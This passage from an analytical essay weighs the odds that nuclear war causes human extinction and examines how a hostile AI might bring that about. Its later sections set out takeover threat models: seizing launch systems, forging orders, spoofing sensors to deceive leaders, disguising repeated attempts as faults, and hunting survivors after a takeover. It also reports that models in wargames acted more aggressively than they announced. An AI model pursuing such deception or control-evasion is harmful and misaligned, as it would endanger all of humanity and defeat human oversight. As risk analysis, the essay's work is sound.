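Grilo takes the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this figure and his estimate from the history of wars, about 6 in 100 trillion. The result is about 93 times lower than the three probabilities alone would give.

The one-in-a-million chance of extinction is the weakest step in Grilo's argument. Grilo bases it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in an ordinary year. But a year in which smoke has blocked most of the sunlight is not ordinary. Grilo might answer that humans are so adaptable that only a disaster would make them as vulnerable as a typical mammal is in an ordinary year. That may be so, but the lifespans of other mammals are not evidence for it.

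He also cites Luke Oman, who helped run an early simulation of the 150 Tg war. Oman guessed that such a war would have a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. Using the higher figure in place of one in a million, and leaving out the history of wars, gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 18 million. That is over 9,000 times Grilo's estimate but far below the tournament's.

The disagreement is mostly about this last step. Combined with Grilo's first two probabilities, the superforecasters' estimate of the yearly risk up to 2050 would imply about a 1 in 155 chance of extinction in a world without enough food, and the nuclear experts' estimate would imply about 1 in 13. The experts' number is hard to reconcile with what Rodriguez found about food and scattered survivors, but Grilo's own number requires extraordinary confidence.

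Grilo's estimate of 6 in a trillion per year requires great confidence in his method. If there were even a one in a million chance that the method was badly wrong and the true yearly risk was 1 in 100,000, that would add 10 in a trillion to his estimate. Grilo agrees that very low estimates should make people suspicious, but he replies that unknown factors could also make the risk lower, and that history offers no sign of a war that could kill everyone. However, factors that lower the risk could reduce his estimate by at most 6 in a trillion, while factors that raise it could add far more. His estimate is better evidence that the risk is small than that it is 6 in a trillion.

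Grilo worked as a contractor for ALLFED when he published the estimate, but says the views are his own. His conclusions don't obviously favour the organisation. He argues that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund work on AI rather than on nuclear war, and that in most nuclear wars, keeping food trade going would save more lives than developing new foods. He puts the yearly risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000, about 1.7 million times his nuclear figure. That number is also largely a guess, based on the lifespan of mammals and then raised tenfold.

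### Larger or deadlier arsenals

All these estimates depend on what weapons exist. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the height of the Cold War, nearly six times as many as now. The tournament's superforecasters expected 13,500 in 2040, but a new arms race could produce many more. The United States spent around a tenth of its economic output on its armed forces in the 1950s. If it spent that share again and put half the money into missiles at $200 million each, it could buy about 7,500 a year, each with several warheads. Factories might not be able to build them that fast, but robots could eventually remove that limit.

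More warheads would add little to the cold once the sky was dark, but they could hit places that earlier plans had left out, including farms and ports in the Southern Hemisphere.

A country could also design weapons to poison land for longer. In 1950 Leo Szilard described bombs surrounded by a material such as cobalt, which the explosion would make radioactive. The cobalt's radiation would halve every five years or so, taking about 53 years to fall to a thousandth of its original level, compared with two weeks for ordinary fallout. People could not wait in a basement until it was safe. Covering every inhabited area would take a huge number of these bombs. No human government has a good reason to build them, since they would kill its own people too, but an AI that did not need people might not have that objection.

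### The assumption behind the estimates

These estimates mostly describe a disaster in which nobody is trying to kill the survivors. One group of forecasters in the tournament thought extinction would require major nuclear powers to try to kill everyone and succeed. They gave this a low probability because human governments are very unlikely to attempt it.

Rodriguez doubts that even survivors with weapons of mass destruction could kill everyone else, because they would struggle to find and reach small groups all over the world without modern transport. An AI that still had satellites, aircraft and working factories could do this much more easily. Her calculation also leaves out any cause of death shared between the groups, and such an AI could become one. People could flee from cold or fallout to Australia and New Zealand, but an AI could easily work out that they had gone there.

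## What a hostile AI would have to do to turn nuclear war into extinction

No AI owns nuclear weapons. To cause a nuclear winter, an AI would have to take control of human weapons, trick states into firing at each other, or frighten people into firing at its machines. Even then, some people would probably live beyond the reach of the explosions and the famine, so an AI trying to cause extinction would need another way to kill the survivors.

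### How an AI might take control of the weapons

RAND's May 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers two ways AI could gain a part in nuclear launch decisions. A government might deliberately give it one, or an AI might break in. In passages quoted in The Sociable's article *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND expects that an AI that got into the decision chain when safeguards were weak would act through computer links, not physical machinery.

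An AI could not launch most nuclear weapons today just by gaining access to a computer. American missile crews, for example, must check that a coded order is genuine and then act together to carry it out. An AI would have to forge an order that the crews believed, or find a country that had removed people from these steps. It wouldn't need to capture every arsenal, though, because if it fired American missiles at Russia, Russia would probably fire back.

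The number of weapons a hostile AI could use depends on where they are. Of the 3,900 or so warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, about 2,100 are on missiles that can launch at short notice. The table assumes that every warhead explodes over a city and makes as much soot as each one does in the worst-case war, in which 4,400 warheads produce 150 Tg. It also assumes, as before, that each gram of soot blocks 5 square metres of sunlight.

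| Warheads used | Soot | Sunlight blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 on high alert | 72 Tg | 50% |
| 3,900 on missiles or at bomber bases | 133 Tg | 73% |
| All 12,240 | 417 Tg | 98% |

The last row is far beyond the worst case that climate researchers usually simulate. Plants would get only about 2 percent of their normal light. But people or robots would first have to take more than 8,000 warheads out of storage and load them onto missiles or aircraft. No computer intrusion could do that. The row also overstates the soot, because the cities with the most fuel would burn first, and thick soot clumps together and falls sooner. An AI that could fire only the weapons already in place could not quite match the usual worst case, even if it aimed all of them at cities.

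### What governments have promised about human control

Governments can make the simplest route harder by keeping AI out of launch decisions. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control in 2022. On 16 November 2024, American and Chinese leaders jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the Chinese commitment a valuable first step. They say putting AI into nuclear operations is a low priority for the Pentagon now, although some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack.

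Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept rules set by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American "no" vote to a wider objection to global control of AI. Yet India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). So at least some of these states seem to accept the principle of human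 control.

Leaders also have a motive to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that could pass launch authority to a junior operator if an attack destroyed the leadership. An automatic threat may also be more convincing, because the leader can't back down. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian news article, describes an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz. They asked over 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 citizens to imagine that Russia had attacked Estonia and threatened NATO with a nuclear strike. When a machine controlled the threat, citizens were over 13 percent more likely to believe it, and members of Parliament were about 9 percent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Many participants did not change their minds, but even a modest advantage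 might tempt a government in a crisis.

These promises bind governments, not a hostile AI, though they would leave it fewer systems to exploit. They also do little to stop a person from launching by mistake. War on the Rocks warns that errors can spread unnoticed through the systems that inform a decision, so a person with full control of the weapons may still act on false information.

### How an AI might provoke a nuclear war

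An AI could supply the false information on purpose. RAND distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders that a rival is about to attack, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated sensor data.

False warnings of attack have happened without AI. In 1979 a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet missile attack, but officers checked their radars and satellites directly and found no sign of one. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. To get past checks like these, an AI would have to deceive several separate systems at once, as well as the people who compare them.

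A hostile AI might be able to try many times to start a nuclear war, because a failed attempt could look like an ordinary fault. If each attempt had a one percent chance of succeeding, about 70 attempts would make a war as likely as not. But each false alarm would make officers less willing to believe the next one, and someone might trace the faults to the AI.

RAND researchers who examined six ways AI could cause a major war concluded that none was likely to trigger one directly. Leaders usually manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. This reasoning is reasonable for AI that upsets relations between states by accident, but less reassuring for an AI that deliberately deceives leaders, because deterrence works poorly on leaders who believe the enemy has already launched its missiles.

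Even if the AI provoked a nuclear war, it would have little control over how the war was fought. Human leaders would choose the targets, might aim mostly at military sites, and could stop after a few explosions. They would have little reason to bomb New Zealand. The war could produce anything from almost no soot to a severe nuclear winter.

### What language models did in simulated nuclear crises

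Leaders might ask an AI for advice in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. All three language models are older than the best now available. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

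| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 percent of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. This figure does not measure the use of nuclear weapons. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

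These results are weak evidence of what a hostile AI would want. The models were playing human leaders with countries to defend, and the models' own survival was not at stake. They may have been imitating what people have written about nuclear strategy, and 21 games is a small sample.

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to a war with AI. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. But an AI that expected people to shut it down on a known date would resemble a player about to lose, and the simulations suggest that its earlier restraint might be a poor predictor of what it did next.

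At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but once a crisis became nuclear, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. If a hostile AI behaved like this, people could not rely on its record of keeping promises to predict whether it would keep a war limited.

### Whether people might use nuclear weapons first

People might also use nuclear weapons against the AI. Michael Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth and use the electromagnetic pulse they produce.

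A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, and around 1,500 to cover all of it. The upper atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, which might give the AI time to respond. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse about tenfold, and many data centres have similar protection.

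Vermeer thinks the plan makes sense only if the pulse would damage enough of the AI's hardware, the United States has enough suitable weapons, the attack would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people, and other nuclear powers would not retaliate. He doubts that all four conditions would hold. If the AI had backup copies or protected robots, people might destroy their own power and communications while it recovered.

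The pulse itself would probably not cause a nuclear winter, because explosions that high would start few fires on the ground. The greater danger is that Russia or China could mistake an American launch against an AI for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate by firing at American cities.

Other ways of stopping a widespread AI might not work either. Vermeer considers shutting down the internet, but it has more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and private and satellite links. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the servers at the top of the internet's address system. Even if all twelve shut their servers down, stored copies would keep most addresses working for about a day, and an AI might not need the system at all. Vermeer also discusses releasing another AI to hunt down the first, but people might lose control of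 that one too. Governments may be more tempted to use nuclear weapons if they have few good alternatives.

Attacking data centres directly with nuclear weapons would produce more soot, especially if they were in or near cities. It would probably still produce much less than aiming the same number of warheads at city centres, because many data centres are in suburbs or open country. Nuclear weapons would also be a strange choice, since conventional bombs could destroy the buildings and cutting the power might make bombing unnecessary.

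### How RAND tested the case for extinction

Vermeer also led RAND's May 2025 study. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

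| Scenario | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered disease | Could not rule out extinction | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Extreme global warming caused by powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Industrial production on a huge scale, in secret |

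For the nuclear scenario, RAND assumed that an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Vermeer argues that even if it aimed them at the places with the most material to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison isn't very reassuring, because a much smaller disaster could still kill every human. His better argument is that there are too few warheads to make all the world's usable farmland radioactive, so some survivors would still have land to farm after the sky cleared.

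RAND was more worried about disease. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone they reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had cut themselves off. The greenhouse gases RAND considered are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the whole Earth too hot for people, and RAND thought this scenario might disprove its hypothesis.

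The study concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of killing everyone, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

Two of these requirements may not always apply. RAND's scenarios need an AI that aims for extinction, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI could kill everyone as a side effect of its own industry, which RAND did not examine. The AI might not have to survive either. If it put killing people above its own survival, it could release long-lasting greenhouse gases, and the planet would go on heating after it broke down. Survival would matter far more after a nuclear war, because the AI would still have to kill the people who had lived through the war.

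Current AI systems do not meet all four requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities would probably improve together, since an AI that could plan for years would also be better at deceiving people. Multiplying four small probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the danger.

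### What more than one kind of attack would add

A hostile AI could combine several methods of attack, and RAND thinks a capable attacker might well do so. A disease, for instance, would not have to be almost perfectly lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. One commenter discussing *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* adds that a nuclear war could lead to the release of biological weapons while disrupting the defences against them. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* also agrees that the risk could be much higher if an attacker combined nuclear weapons with other weapons.

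Multiplying the death rates of separate disasters can overstate how many people a combined attack would kill, because whatever helps people survive one disaster may also help them survive the next. If three disasters each killed 99 percent of the people left, only 8,200 of today's 8.2 billion would remain. But a remote island with its own food might escape the bombs, the famine and the disease. The second and third disasters would then kill a much smaller share than the first.

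The methods could also interfere with each other. A nuclear war would destroy much of the industry needed to make greenhouse gases on a large scale, and by stopping most travel it would slow the spread of disease. Combined attacks are still more dangerous than nuclear winter alone, especially because each would leave people with fewer hospitals, fuel supplies and governments to help them through the next, but the survivors would be the people hardest to reach.

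### Whether an AI that had won could take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom have to kill most of the population first. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. By its count, the bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's roughly nine million inhabitants. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate the media or pay people with stolen money. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the rest of the population.

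The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This is a good answer to the claim that AI would find it very hard to kill everyone by any means, but it does not weaken RAND's finding about nuclear weapons. RAND treated an AI deceiving the people who control the weapons, or gaining unauthorised control of them, as serious risks and doubted only that either would lead to extinction.

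One unconvinced reader of the Observatory's reply pointed out that taking control of the world does not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, and that RAND had deliberately studied extinction, not takeover. Another wanted the critics to describe an actual strategy. The answer was that a ruler can turn people against one another, or have a few of them make a weapon without telling them what it is for.

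During their occupation of the Netherlands, the Germans used Dutch population records and police to find the country's Jews, and murdered about three-quarters of them. Control of the country made particular people much easier to find, but Allied armies ended that control after five years. An AI that ruled the whole world would face no outside army, though it might face a revolt, a rival AI or a breakdown of its own machines.

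Suppose a nuclear winter left 820 million people alive, and the AI then reduced their number by a fixed share h each year, after counting births. The number left after t years would be

820 million × (1 − h)^t.

The table's last column shows the chance that the AI keeps control for long enough, assuming a 1% chance of losing it each year.

| Fall in survivors each year | Years until fewer than one person is left | Chance that the AI keeps control throughout |
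|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 74% |
| 20% | 92 | 40% |
| 10% | 195 | 14% |

A long campaign can therefore make up for poor weapons, but only if the AI's rule is very secure. If its yearly risk of losing control were 0.1 percent instead of one percent, even the slowest campaign would have an 82 percent chance of lasting long enough. In practice, the search would probably slow as the survivors became fewer and better hidden. If births ever outpaced killings, the campaign would fail.

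The Observatory is right that RAND's four requirements would be easier to meet after an AI victory. An AI that ruled the world would already control the physical systems and would have little need to deceive anyone. It would still need a reason to keep killing for decades, and machines that could run without people.

### Whether nuclear winter would be the killer, a first blow or a by-product

Nuclear winter is a poor way to kill the last survivors. It could starve billions, but an AI could not direct the cold at the people who survived. It would also be slow and obvious, so people in places such as Australia would have months to ration food and change their crops.

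Nuclear war makes more sense as a first blow, because it could destroy governments, armies and the factories that might build a rival AI. An AI that expected a rival to strike soon might take the risk even though the war would damage its own machines. But the explosions would cause most of this destruction, not the nuclear winter. Farmers in neutral countries who starved a year later would have posed little threat to the AI, and the darkness would reduce its own solar power.

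Nuclear winter would help mainly an AI that was already trying to kill everyone. It would leave fewer people to find, many of them in a few places that are easy to identify from a climate map. The AI could then attack those places if it still had working aircraft and factories, but it might be unable to reach them if it had lost its factories in the war.

In most of the ways a nuclear war with AI might start, nuclear winter is therefore best seen as a by-product. Deceived leaders would be trying to defend their countries, people firing at the AI's machines would be trying to save themselves, and an AI that launched the weapons would most likely be trying to win. None of these aims would require the smoke that causes nuclear winter. An indifferent AI might even target military bases far from cities, if that worked equally well, to protect its power supply.
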